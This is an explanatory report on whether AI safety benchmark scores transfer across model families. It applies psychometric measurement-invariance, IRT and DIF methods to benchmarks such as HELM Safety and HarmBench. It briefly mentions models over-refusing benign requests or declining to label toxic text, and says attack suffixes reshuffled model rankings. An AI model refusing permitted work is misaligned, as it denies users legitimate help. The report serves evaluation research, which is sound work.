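# Whether AI safety scores validated on one model family transfer to other model families

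## What does it mean for a safety score to transfer to another model family?

A safety score is a number that summarises how a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, responds to a fixed set of test prompts. Most of the prompts ask for something the model should not provide, such as instructions for a weapon or a threatening letter, and the score measures how often the model declines. Companies consult these scores when they choose a model, and developers publish them in the documents that accompany a release.

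A safety score deserves trust only if someone has checked that it measures the property it is named for, and people do that checking on particular models, often from a handful of developers. The question of transfer is whether the result also holds for other model families. A model family here means models that share a developer or a base model (the general network that a developer then trains further for a given purpose), and so share much of their training data and methods. The boundaries between families are not sharp, since developers build on one another's models.

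### From prompts to a number

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing collections of prompts into a public leaderboard at Stanford University and ran 24 models on it. A safe model should refuse the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" but answer "How can I kill a docker process?", because a docker process is only running software. For four of the collections, two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, grade how harmless each answer is, and the leaderboard takes the mean of their grades. The fifth collection, on social bias, uses multiple-choice questions and needs no grader. The leaderboard then averages over the prompts in each collection and over the five collections to give a score between 0 and 1, with higher meaning safer.

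In this report, an item is a test prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer, so the same prompt with a stricter rule is a different item. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that labels an answer safe or unsafe. The response matrix is a table of which models passed which items, with one row per model and one column per item.

The average discards most of the information in that table. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the table itself for a later release of HELM Safety. For HarmBench, the hardest of the collections, it covers 81 models and 398 usable items, or about 32,000 cells, and counts an answer as a pass only when both judges gave it a perfect grade. The average pass rate under this rule was 0.67. On three other collections of harmful requests it was between 0.92 and 0.94, with almost every model passing almost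 every item. A benchmark with such uniformly high scores is saturated. It may still distinguish weak models, but it provides almost no information about differences among the models now on the leaderboard. Kaiyom and colleagues had already noticed signs of saturation in 2024.

On other benchmarks, lower scores are better. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports the percentage of answers that violate its written policy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, and a jury of several language models that judges the answers. The top grade requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 of the 12,000 answers. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system.

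### Validity belongs to the inference

The 398 prompts matter only as evidence of an underlying attribute, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes, uses the term "construct" for the attribute that a score is meant to measure. No one can observe the construct directly, so statisticians represent it in a statistical model with a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that they estimate from the pattern of passes and failures.

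Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning people read into a score and the actions they take on it, rather than of the test itself. A score depends on who answers as well as on the questions, so he treated whether its meaning holds across different populations as a persistent empirical question. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint reference work of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), takes the same view and adds that anyone who puts a score to a use its developer has not supported must supply the evidence for that use. A buyer who applies a safety score to a model family that the score's developers never examined arguably has to supply that evidence.

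The worry also applies beyond transfer between model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a general pattern in which safety metrics improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

When someone reports that a safety score was validated, they often mean that the judge agreed with human raters. For AILuminate, three people labelled each answer in a sample drawn from several AI systems, the majority decided the label, and MLCommons used the labels to tune the models on its jury. Another kind of evidence is item analysis, which uses the response matrix to check whether the items separate the models at all and whether models that pass one item tend to pass the others, as they should if a single latent trait drives the responses. An evaluator may also correlate the score with some other behaviour, such as how well the same models resist deliberate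 attacks.

All of these are useful, but they measure different things, and each result comes from whichever models the evaluator used. If a judge agrees with people 95% of the time on answers from one developer's models, that figure has been shown only for those answers.

### Three claims that "transfer" can make

Someone who says that a safety score transfers to a new family may be claiming any of three things.

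The construct claim is that the score measures the same attribute on the same scale in both families, so a model that scores 0.8 in the new family has as strong a tendency to refuse as a model that scored 0.8 in the old one. Psychometricians call the formal version of this property "measurement invariance."

The judge claim is that the judge labels the new family's answers as accurately as it labelled the old family's. Ghosh and colleagues report that judge error is the largest source of error they have observed in AILuminate, and that their jury leans towards calling safe answers unsafe. They add that the same bias affects the reference system's score, so much of it cancels out when a new system is compared with the reference. That is reasonable as long as the judge errs equally often on both systems. Suppose that each system violates the policy in 1% of its answers, and that the judge catches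 every violation but also wrongly flags 2% of the reference system's safe answers and 5% of the new system's. The measured rates come to about 3% and 6%, so the new system drops from "Good" to "Fair" even though both systems violate the policy equally often.

The prediction claim is that models from different families with the same score will behave the same way when people use them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models that received test prompts directly with the same models inside scaffolds, software that routes a task through a series of model calls. One simple scaffold produced about one additional failure for every 14 cases. If the size of this increase varies between families, the same score no longer predicts the same behaviour.

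Attacks can change how models rank in a similar way. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, once with plain prompts and once with odd-looking text that an automated method had added to break the models' safeguards. On the plain prompts, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku led Meta's Llama 3 8B by 0.913 to 0.727. Under attack they scored about the same, at 0.625 and 0.630. These nine models from 2024 are not good evidence of a family effect, though, because the drop in score also ranged from about 10% to 56% among OpenAI's models alone. The safer conclusion is that a model's score on plain prompts did not determine its score under attack, whichever company had built it.

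Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. The judge may label every answer correctly while the items measure something other than refusal in the new family. The trait may also be the same but the judge may mislabel answers, for example because it learned from flat refusals and the new models decline by offering a harmless alternative. Even if the items and the judge both work, the score may not predict how a model behaves inside a scaffold. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) separates these claims in its method. It proposes a chain of checks for teams that must choose between models where no labelled safety benchmark exists, such as for a Norwegian public service. If the checks pass, a team can treat score differences as evidence about which model is safer under the test, but it still has to show that the test fits the service.

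### The crying item

Depression questionnaires contain a well-studied example of an item that works differently in two groups of people. Respondents to the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale rate how often each of 20 statements applied to them in the past week, from 0 (rarely or never) to 3 (most of the time), and their score is the sum of these ratings. One statement is "I had crying spells".

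In *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013) pooled five samples totalling about 4,600 people and plotted which answer men and women with the same total score were most likely to give. The curves for men and women differed markedly only on the crying item. At low totals, both sexes chose 0. Among the most depressed, women tended to answer 2 or 3, while men mostly went no higher than 1. The item therefore inflates women's totals relative to those of equally depressed men. Subtracting a fixed amount from women's totals would not correct this, because the gap appears only towards the severe end of the scale.

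The study is limited because the researchers matched people on a total that includes the crying item itself and compared the curves by eye. But *State of the psychometric methods* (2019) supports the finding. It examined a different pool of 51 items, holding the estimated level of depression constant, and found three that men and women answered differently. Two were about crying, and men had to be more depressed than women to endorse them.

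A questionnaire with such an item can still be useful for some purposes. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* (2026) examined a ten-item screen for older adults in which women endorsed four items more readily than comparable men, with a large gap on "feel like crying". The screen still distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in both sexes. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person without depression, was 0.856 for men and 0.817 for women, with overlapping margins of error. The construct claim therefore fails for some items, but a version of the prediction claim still holds.

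That statistic, however, compares women only with women and men only with men. Adding one point to every woman's score would not change it, but a cut-off shared by both sexes would then flag more women. Similarly, a safety score could rank models correctly within each family and still mislead a buyer comparing models from different families.

### Two families with the same score

A hypothetical example shows how this might look for language models. A benchmark has 100 prompts: 50 ask directly for something dangerous, 30 wrap such a request in a story, and 20 ask for the text of a copyrighted work. A typical model from each of two families passes the following numbers of prompts.

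| Kind of prompt | Items | Family A passes | Family B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dangerous request | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Dangerous request inside a story | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Request for copyrighted text | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Families A and B both score 80% on these 100 prompts. That score correctly reflects how many violations each committed, but it is a poor measure of their tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because 18 of A's 20 failures consist of reciting copyrighted text. Without the copyright prompts, A scores 97.5% and B scores 75%.

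Suppose an evaluator had validated the score only on family B, where a model that scores 80% answers one dangerous request in four. The evaluator might well conclude that a score of 80% means this for any model. But a family A model with the same score answers only one in forty, so the evaluator would overestimate how often it answers dangerous requests by a factor of ten, even though the validation on family B was sound.

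### Why families might differ

HarmBench contains 100 copyright prompts like those in the table. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised a novel cannot recite it, so it passes the item without refusing. Messick described a similar problem in tests for people, where a reading test is too easy for those who already know the passage. Model families are trained on different text, so they will have memorised different works.

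The way a model phrases its answers can affect its score as much as what it has memorized. Under AILuminate's rules for medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, raters accept advice if the response includes a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice is accurate. A developer that trains its models to add a standard warning will get passes on those items across its whole range.

Some models abstain more readily than others. The social-bias questions in HELM Safety include "I don't know" as an option, which is the correct answer when the story gives no grounds for blaming either person. A model that habitually abstains gets the same score on those questions as one that recognizes the lack of evidence. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked models to label toxic text. GPT-4o declined 2% of the time, while the Claude, Llama and Gemini models declined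 22.5%, 34.4% and 51.9% of the time, respectively.

Models from one developer come out of shared training pipelines, as Stewart and colleagues note, so a quirk of the pipeline can cause differences like these in most of the family at once. Testing more models from the same family does not average out such shared differences, whereas differences that varied randomly between models would tend to cancel in a large enough sample.

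## What is measurement invariance, and how is it tested?

Measurement invariance means that group membership, here a model's family, affects the score only through the trait being measured. Suppose the trait is the inclination to refuse dangerous requests. If a quirk shared by one developer's models makes them more inclined to refuse, their higher safety score reflects a real difference from other families. If the quirk changes the score without changing that inclination, as memorised text does on the copyright prompts, the comparison is misleading.

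### The definition

For a set of results Y, the condition reads:

P(Y | trait, group) = P(Y | trait)

The vertical bar means "given". Among test-takers with the same level of the latent trait, the chance of each result does not depend on their group. If two models are equally inclined to refuse, knowing which company built them should not help predict which prompts they pass.

Scores can be comparable and still differ, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. If family A's models refuse more often than family B's, the test is still invariant as long as the difference in the trait itself, which psychometricians call impact, explains the whole gap in scores.

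The definition goes back to a 1989 article by the psychometrician G. J. Mellenbergh. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted it and worked out its consequences. He warned that a test that works alike for men and women may not work alike across groups defined by both sex and age. Similarly, evidence that a safety score works alike across developers would not show that it works alike across each developer's older and newer models.

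Meredith also suggested why invariance fails. If a test depends on a second attribute besides the intended one, and the groups differ in that attribute, the items will look biased to an analyst who models only the intended one. For the copyright prompts, the second attribute is memory of the text.

Because the trait is unobserved, an analyst can check the definition only through a statistical model, most commonly the factor model.

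### Intercepts and loadings

For a single item, the factor model is:

y = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here y is the score on the item, such as a judge's grade from 1 to 5 averaged over one category of harmful requests. The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error includes everything else that affects the item's score.

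Suppose the loading is 1 in both families, but the intercept is 2.0 in family A and 1.5 in family B. A model from A with a trait of 1 should score 2.0 + 1 × 1 = 3.0, and a model from B with the same trait should score 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. The scores differ by 0.5 even though the two models are equally inclined to refuse. Equal scores would also mislead, as they did for the two families that both scored 80%, because a model from B needs a trait of 1.5 to reach the 3.0 that a model from A reaches with a trait of 1.

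The same holds for group averages, because a family's average score is the intercept plus the loading times the family's average trait. In a tutorial on the method, Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain that if the relation between trait and score is not stable, an observed gap in means may come from the trait or from that relation.

Meredith gave an example from his own data, the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. He used a model with three underlying abilities. The model fitted poorly (p = 0.002) when those abilities had to account for every sex difference in the scores. It fitted acceptably (p = 0.184) once he allowed some tests to have a sex difference that the abilities did not explain. One was a test of general information, where Meredith thought the difference was almost surely due to the men's higher education. If so, the intercept for that test reflected schooling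 as well as ability.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. The table follows the summary by Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is equal in all groups | What an analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relations between the trait and other variables |
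| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average trait of each group |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as for scalar, though some authors demand this level for any comparison |

Temperature scales roughly illustrate the first three levels. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature, but their degrees differ in size and their zero points differ, which corresponds to configural invariance. Celsius and kelvin have degrees of the same size but different zero points, which corresponds to metric invariance. If both thermometers use the same scale, which corresponds to scalar invariance, someone can compare their readings directly to tell which room is warmer.

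In the example with intercepts of 2.0 and 1.5, the loadings are equal, so metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails. Suppose both developers retrain their models and the trait rises from 1 to 2 in each. The score rises from 3.0 to 4.0 in family A and from 2.5 to 3.5 in family B. An evaluator who sees a rise of 1.0 in both can correctly conclude that the retraining worked equally well, but cannot tell from the scores which model is now safer. If the loading in family B were 0.5, the same improvement would raise B's score by only 0.5, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the retraining worked less well in B.

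Equal loadings also let an analyst compare across families how strongly the trait is related to another variable, such as model size. The comparison has to use unstandardised coefficients, for example the change in the trait per doubling of size, because correlations also depend on how much the models within each family vary.

Authors disagree about strict invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues say it has no direct consequences for comparing means or relations between groups, and that most applied studies do not test it. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as necessary for comparing constructs at all. Meredith required it for fairness in selection, because a larger error in one group gives equally qualified people different chances of being chosen.

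How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose that models from two families all have an expected score of 3.0 and that a buyer accepts any model that scores at least 3.2. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one family and 0.3 in the other, about 2% of these models pass in the first family and 25% in the second. Comparing the families' averages would correctly show no difference, but using the threshold favours the family with the noisier scores.

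Pass/fail items raise the requirement further. In a standard model of these items, each answer reflects a hidden continuous response, and the test-taker passes when that response crosses a threshold. Meredith asserted, without proof, that the curve linking the trait to the chance of passing is then the same in every group only if the hidden responses meet the strict level. This is because more noise flattens the curve, as test-takers well above the threshold fail more often and those well below it pass more often. Error variances therefore matter even for averages when the items are pass/fail, as most safety items are.

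### Fitting the models step by step

Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, introduced by the statistician Karl Jöreskog in 1971, is the usual way to find out which level of invariance holds. It is "confirmatory" because the analyst states in advance which items measure which trait, and "multi-group" because the analyst fits the factor model to all groups at once.

The analyst starts with each item's average score in each group and the covariances between items, which measure how strongly the items rise and fall together. Any choice of loadings, intercepts and trait averages implies particular values for these averages and covariances. Software searches for the choice whose implied values are closest to the observed ones. A chi-square statistic measures the remaining misfit, with larger values indicating a worse fit.

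The trait has no natural unit or zero, so the analyst has to set both, for example by giving the trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the configural model, the analyst does this separately in every group and leaves all loadings and intercepts free. In the metric model, the analyst sets the loadings equal across groups and estimates the trait's variance in all groups but one. In the scalar model, the analyst also sets the intercepts equal across groups and estimates the trait's mean in all groups but that same one. Most people test invariance in order to compare these means.

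Each model in this sequence is a special case of the one before, so it can never fit better. The likelihood-ratio test measures how much worse it fits by the increase in chi-square from one model to the next. If the new constraints are true, this increase should on average be close to the number of constraints added, and a much larger increase is evidence against them.

*A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare*, a study of leadership and job satisfaction in Italy, ran this sequence on two professional groups and reported the following values. Each increase is one reported value subtracted from another.

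| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Increase in chi-square | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1191.47 | 440 | | 0.921 |
| Equal loadings | 1237.05 | 458 | 45.6 | 0.918 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | 1343.57 | 476 | 106.5 | 0.909 |

Each step adds 18 constraints and therefore 18 degrees of freedom. If all 18 constraints are true, chi-square rises by more than 28.9 in only one of 20 samples on average. The likelihood-ratio test therefore rejects equal loadings and, even more clearly, equal intercepts. The study still concluded that both held, because it relied on the last column.

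The CFI, or comparative fit index, relates the misfit of a model to the misfit of a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with one another. Its formula is:

CFI = 1 − (chi-square − degrees of freedom) / (the same difference for the baseline model)

A CFI of 1 means no misfit beyond what chance would produce. Researchers commonly accept a new set of constraints if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Here it fell by 0.003 and then by 0.009.

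The figures in the table show how much the two standards differ. The configural model's chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom by 751. Given its CFI of 0.921, the same difference for the baseline model is about 9,500. A fall of 0.01 in the CFI therefore corresponds to about 95 points of additional misfit, whereas the likelihood-ratio test allows about 11.

Neither number is obviously the right one to use. The likelihood-ratio test depends heavily on sample size. With a tenth as many respondents and the same differences between the groups, the two increases would average about 21 and 27, and neither would be significant. An analyst with few respondents would typically accept constraints that an analyst with many would reject. The CFI is less sensitive to sample size, but someone has to decide how large a fall is too large.

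### Where the cut-offs come from

The 0.01 rule comes from simulations. In 2002 Cheung and Rensvold simulated data for two groups and recorded how 20 fit indices changed when they added invariance constraints. They recommended three, including the CFI, because changes in these did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Fang Fang Chen's 2007 simulations led to a similar limit for the CFI and a limit of 0.015 on the rise in the RMSEA, an index of misfit per degree of freedom. Chen proposed stricter limits for small samples.

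Evidence supports using such indices. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant. The alternative indices depended much less on sample size than the chi-square tests did and were more sensitive to the lack of invariance.

The case for a single fixed cutoff is weaker. The fit indices were originally used to measure how well a model reproduces covariances, whereas scalar invariance concerns means. *Using Δgoodness-of-fit Indexes in Assessing Mean Structure Invariance* raises this doubt about the intercept step, on which comparisons of average safety depend. In simulations with pass/fail items, a cutoff of 0.01 also failed to detect differences large enough to distort comparisons between groups. A safety benchmark with pass/fail items could therefore meet the usual cutoff and still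 favour one model family.

With many groups, the tests can instead wrongly reject invariance. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of an eight-item health questionnaire, notes that the 0.01 limit may be too strict in such cases, and that false alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Each loading or intercept requires one pairwise comparison for two groups and 45 for ten.

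Analysts also have some freedom in applying the rule. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* compared people with and without a history of common mental disorders on a short recovery questionnaire. When the researchers constrained the item thresholds to be equal across the two groups, the CFI fell by 0.011, just over the limit. They accepted scalar invariance because two other indices were acceptable. That judgement is defensible, but a stricter team could have reported a failure from the same data.

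*Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed how psychologists test for invariance. The vast majority of tests used alternative fit indices, and tests that reported these indices tended to reach higher levels of invariance. This could be because the indices are more lenient, or because researchers prefer to report them when the chi-square test rejects invariance. Either way, a claim that a score "passed" an invariance test is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion.

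Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers habitually accept the configural model without testing it properly, although every later comparison builds on it. In the Italian study, for example, the configural model has a chi-square of 1,191 on 440 degrees of freedom, so a strict test rejects it before the analyst adds any equality constraints. A poor configural model may mean that the items measure two traits rather than one. For instance, if refusing to help with weapons and refusing to write insults are separate tendencies, equal loadings on a single "refusal" trait would mean little.

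### What to do when invariance fails

Full scalar invariance rarely holds in survey data, according to Leitgöb and colleagues. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to compare groups when some intercepts or loadings differ, and each depends on an assumption about how many differ and by how much.

The oldest approach, from a 1989 article by Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén, is partial invariance. The analyst keeps the constraints on the items that behave alike across groups and drops them on the rest. To find the items that differ, many analysts use the modification index, an estimate of how far chi-square would fall if they dropped a particular constraint. They drop the constraint with the largest index, fit the model again and repeat until the fit is acceptable. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists this method alongside two alternatives, a direct comparison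 of items and the alignment method.

In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (1993), Reise, Widaman and Pugh applied partial invariance to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. Researchers disagree about how many items must behave alike. Byrne and her colleagues suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found this insufficient, and a more detailed 2019 simulation that found partial invariance adequate under various conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found that researchers reported partial invariance for about a third of invariance tests, so the question affects many published comparisons.

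Partial invariance makes the estimated trait means comparable, but not the raw averages. Suppose a test has three items, each with a loading of 1, and both families have an average trait of 1. All intercepts are 2.0 except the first item's intercept in family B, which is 1.5. Family A averages 3.0 on every item, while family B averages 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0, or 2.83 overall. A factor model that lets the first intercept differ between families would correctly find no difference in the trait, but a leaderboard that publishes raw averages would still rank B below A.

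The scores 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0 in this example also fit a second explanation, in which family B has a trait 0.5 lower and the second and third items are each 0.5 easier for it. Both explanations reproduce the averages exactly, so the statistics cannot show which is correct. Analysts choose the first because it involves one unusual item instead of two, but the simpler explanation can be wrong. In each row of the next table, the two families have the same average trait, and only the number of items with a lower intercept in B changes.

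| Items with a lower intercept in B | B's average on items 1, 2 and 3 | Account with the fewest unusual items |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2.5, 3.0, 3.0 | The trait is equal and item 1 is harder for B |
| Items 1 and 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 | B's trait is 0.5 lower and item 3 is easier for B |
| All three | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | B's trait is 0.5 lower and no item is unusual |

In the last row, the test looks perfectly invariant, but the conclusion about the families is wrong. A larger sample would not help, because a shift that affects all items in proportion to their loadings produces the same data as a real difference in the trait. Something like this could happen if a judge marked down one developer's usual phrasing on every prompt. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the response matrix, such as human reviews of the answers, to discover it.

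The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014, favours solutions in which few items behave differently between groups. The analyst fits only the configural model, in which the trait means and variances can be changed without affecting the fit because the loadings and intercepts change to compensate. A program then picks the means and variances that minimise the total difference in loadings and intercepts between groups.

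The penalty for each difference is roughly the square root of its size, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several small ones. In the second row of the table, assuming equal traits leaves two gaps of 0.5 and a penalty of about 1.41. Assuming that B's trait is 0.25 lower leaves three gaps of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5. Assuming that it is 0.5 lower leaves one gap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.71. The program selects this last assumption because it has the smallest penalty, but B's trait is not actually 0.5 lower in this case.

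Alignment assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that fewer than 20% should differ, and that the differences should be spread across the groups. They do not consider the percentage decisive, and cite a case in which the method worked when half differed. The method also requires the true values to be the simplest account of the data, which an analyst cannot verify from the data alone.

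Alignment has the practical advantage of handling many groups in one step. Asparouhov and Muthén write that the long series of corrections in the older approach "could easily lead to the wrong model". In *IRT studies of many groups* (2014), they extended alignment to items with two possible outcomes and applied it to knowledge questions from two surveys across countries. Pass/fail safety items also have two possible outcomes.

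Approximate Bayesian invariance makes the opposite assumption, that many loadings and intercepts differ, but only slightly. The analyst keeps the differences close to zero, rather than exactly zero, by using a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst expects before seeing the data. A typical prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so the analyst expects about 95% of differences to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

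This works well when there are many groups and the small differences cancel out, but badly when one item differs a lot. The gap of 0.5 in the example is five standard deviations from zero, so the prior would pull that item's estimate towards the average and push the estimates for the unaffected items away from their true values. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore advise caution when differences are large or systematic. A habit that a developer trains into all its models is likely to cause systematic differences.

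The result also depends on the prior variance the analyst picks, and simulations have not established which value is best. One suggestion is to try several and keep the smallest that still fits well. But Leitgöb and colleagues report from an analysis of country data that a model can fit well even when the choice of prior changes the ranking of the countries. An evaluator who used the method for a safety leaderboard would do well to publish the ranking under more than one prior.

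Both alignment and the Bayesian approach can also work poorly when the groups form clusters. Countries within a cultural region often resemble one another, and the two methods then tend to treat the largest cluster as the norm and the others as deviations from it. Model families could also cluster if several developers start from the same base model. Leitgöb and colleagues describe alternatives for this case, including a method that sorts groups into subsets with shared loadings and intercepts and allows the subsets to differ. An analyst can then compare average traits within a subset. Some data do not support comparisons between subsets, whichever method is used.

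## How is a single test item checked for group differences?

The factor models described so far test all the items of a benchmark together. An evaluator who suspects one prompt, such as a request for the text of a novel, needs to check that item alone. Evaluators usually do this by taking models from two families that have the same level of the latent trait and seeing whether they pass the item equally often.

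### A curve for every item

Item response theory (IRT) describes each pass/fail item by a curve that gives the chance of passing at every level of the trait. In the two-parameter model, the curve is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's latent trait, such as a model's inclination to refuse harmful requests. The difficulty b is the level of the trait at which the chance of passing is 50%, and the discrimination a is how steeply the chance rises around that level. On a refusal test, a difficult item is a harmful request that even fairly cautious models tend to fulfil.

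If an item has discrimination a = 1.2 and difficulty b = 0, a model with a trait of 0 has a 50% chance of passing, and a model with a trait of 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. If the difficulty were 0.8 instead, the curve would move to the right and the second model's chance would fall to 56%. If the difficulty stayed at 0 but the discrimination were 0.6, the curve would be flatter and the second model's chance would be 65%.

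The one-parameter, or Rasch, model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing, which suits multiple-choice questions because test-takers can guess the answer. Multidimensional models replace the single trait with several and give each item a separate discrimination for each trait.

Calibration means estimating the items' difficulties and discriminations from the response matrix. These estimates describe how the items worked for the models in the analyst's pool, so the same curves may not apply to a new model family.

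### Differential item functioning and impact

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if groups matched on the latent trait still pass it at different rates. In IRT terms, the item has a different curve in each group. Briggs's teaching chapter, *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrates two kinds of DIF with pairs of curves. The table gives the chances of passing implied by those curves, with the two groups relabelled as model families.

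| Trait | Uniform DIF: family A (a = 1.2, b = 0) | Uniform DIF: family B (a = 1.2, b = 0.8) | Non-uniform DIF: family A (a = 1.5, b = 0) | Non-uniform DIF: family B (a = 0.6, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23% | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 56% | 82% | 65% |

DIF is uniform when the item is harder for one family at every level of the trait. It is non-uniform when the gap depends on the trait level, and the advantage may even switch from one family to the other, as in the last two columns. The crying item is non-uniform because men and women answered it differently only towards the severe end of the depression scale. In the factor model, a difference in difficulty corresponds to unequal intercepts, and a difference in discrimination corresponds to unequal loadings.

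A family can have a much lower pass rate on an item that shows no DIF. Suppose an evaluator sorts 40 models into low and high bands by overall score, and the models pass one item as follows.

| Band | Family A passes | Family B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| High | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Both | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Family A is ahead by 15 percentage points overall, but models in the same band do equally well regardless of family. The gap is entirely impact, meaning a real difference in the trait between the families. The same pattern occurs in real data from HarmBench, where closed models averaged 0.776 and openly available ones 0.507, yet Stewart and colleagues found no item with DIF between the two groups.

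The size of a raw gap is therefore a poor guide to DIF. Briggs analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Male students led by 5.9 percentage points on one item, but little of that gap remained after matching. Female students led by only 3.1 points on another, yet that item showed more DIF. Male students did somewhat better on most of the test, so a small female lead on one item is more surprising than a larger male lead.

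Researchers use the word "impact" inconsistently. Briggs uses it for any raw difference in performance on an item, including one caused by bias. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, describes impact as a kind of DIF that arises from true differences in ability. Under the definition used here, however, a difference that disappears after proper matching is not DIF.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method, worked by hand

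The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the most widely used method that does not need an IRT model. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discussed its use for test items. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, counts each group's passes and failures on the item within each band, and combines the bands into one odds ratio.

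Suppose each family has ten models in the low band and ten in the high band. The counts on the suspect item are as follows.

| Band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | A passes × B fails ÷ 20 | A fails × B passes ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Sum | | | | | 3.45 | 0.95 |

The divisor of 20 is the number of models in each band. The common odds ratio is 3.45 / 0.95, or about 3.6, so the odds that a model from family A passes the item are about 3.6 times the odds for a comparable model from family B. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The ratios within the two bands are 3.5 and 3.9, so a single figure summarises them well.

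The next step is to find out whether chance could explain the result. Models passed the item 9 times in the low band and 16 times in the high band. If the family made no difference, family A would on average have half of these passes, or 12.5, because each band contains equal numbers from both families. It actually has 15. With the totals in each band held fixed, the variance of A's number of passes is 1.30 in the low band and 0.84 in the high band, or 2.14 in all. The chi-square statistic is:

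(|15 − 12.5| − 0.5)² / 2.14 = 1.9

The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which accounts for passes being whole numbers. A chi-square of 1.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.8 to 16, so the data are compatible with anything from no DIF to a very large amount.

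The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, converts the odds ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

Negative values mean that the item is harder for the group whose treatment is in question. For family B, the example gives a delta of about −3.0. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, explains how ETS sorts items into three classes:

| Class | Rule |
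|---|---|
| A | Delta is not significantly different from zero, or its size is below 1.0 |
| B | Everything else |
| C | The size of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

A delta of 3.0 is twice the size needed for class C, but the item falls into class A because the difference is not statistically significant. Class A normally contains items with little or no DIF, but with only 40 models it can also contain items with too little data to judge. With 80 models and the same pass rates, the chi-square would be about 4.8 (p about 0.03), and the item would leave class A.

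*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often detects little of the DIF that is present, even in large samples.

An odds ratio is also hard to picture. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains a companion method, standardization, that ETS uses to describe the size of DIF. It averages the gap in pass rates across the bands, usually weighting each band by the number of test-takers from the group of concern. In the example, the gap is 30 percentage points in the low band and 20 in the high band. Half of family B's models are in each band, so the average gap is 25 points.

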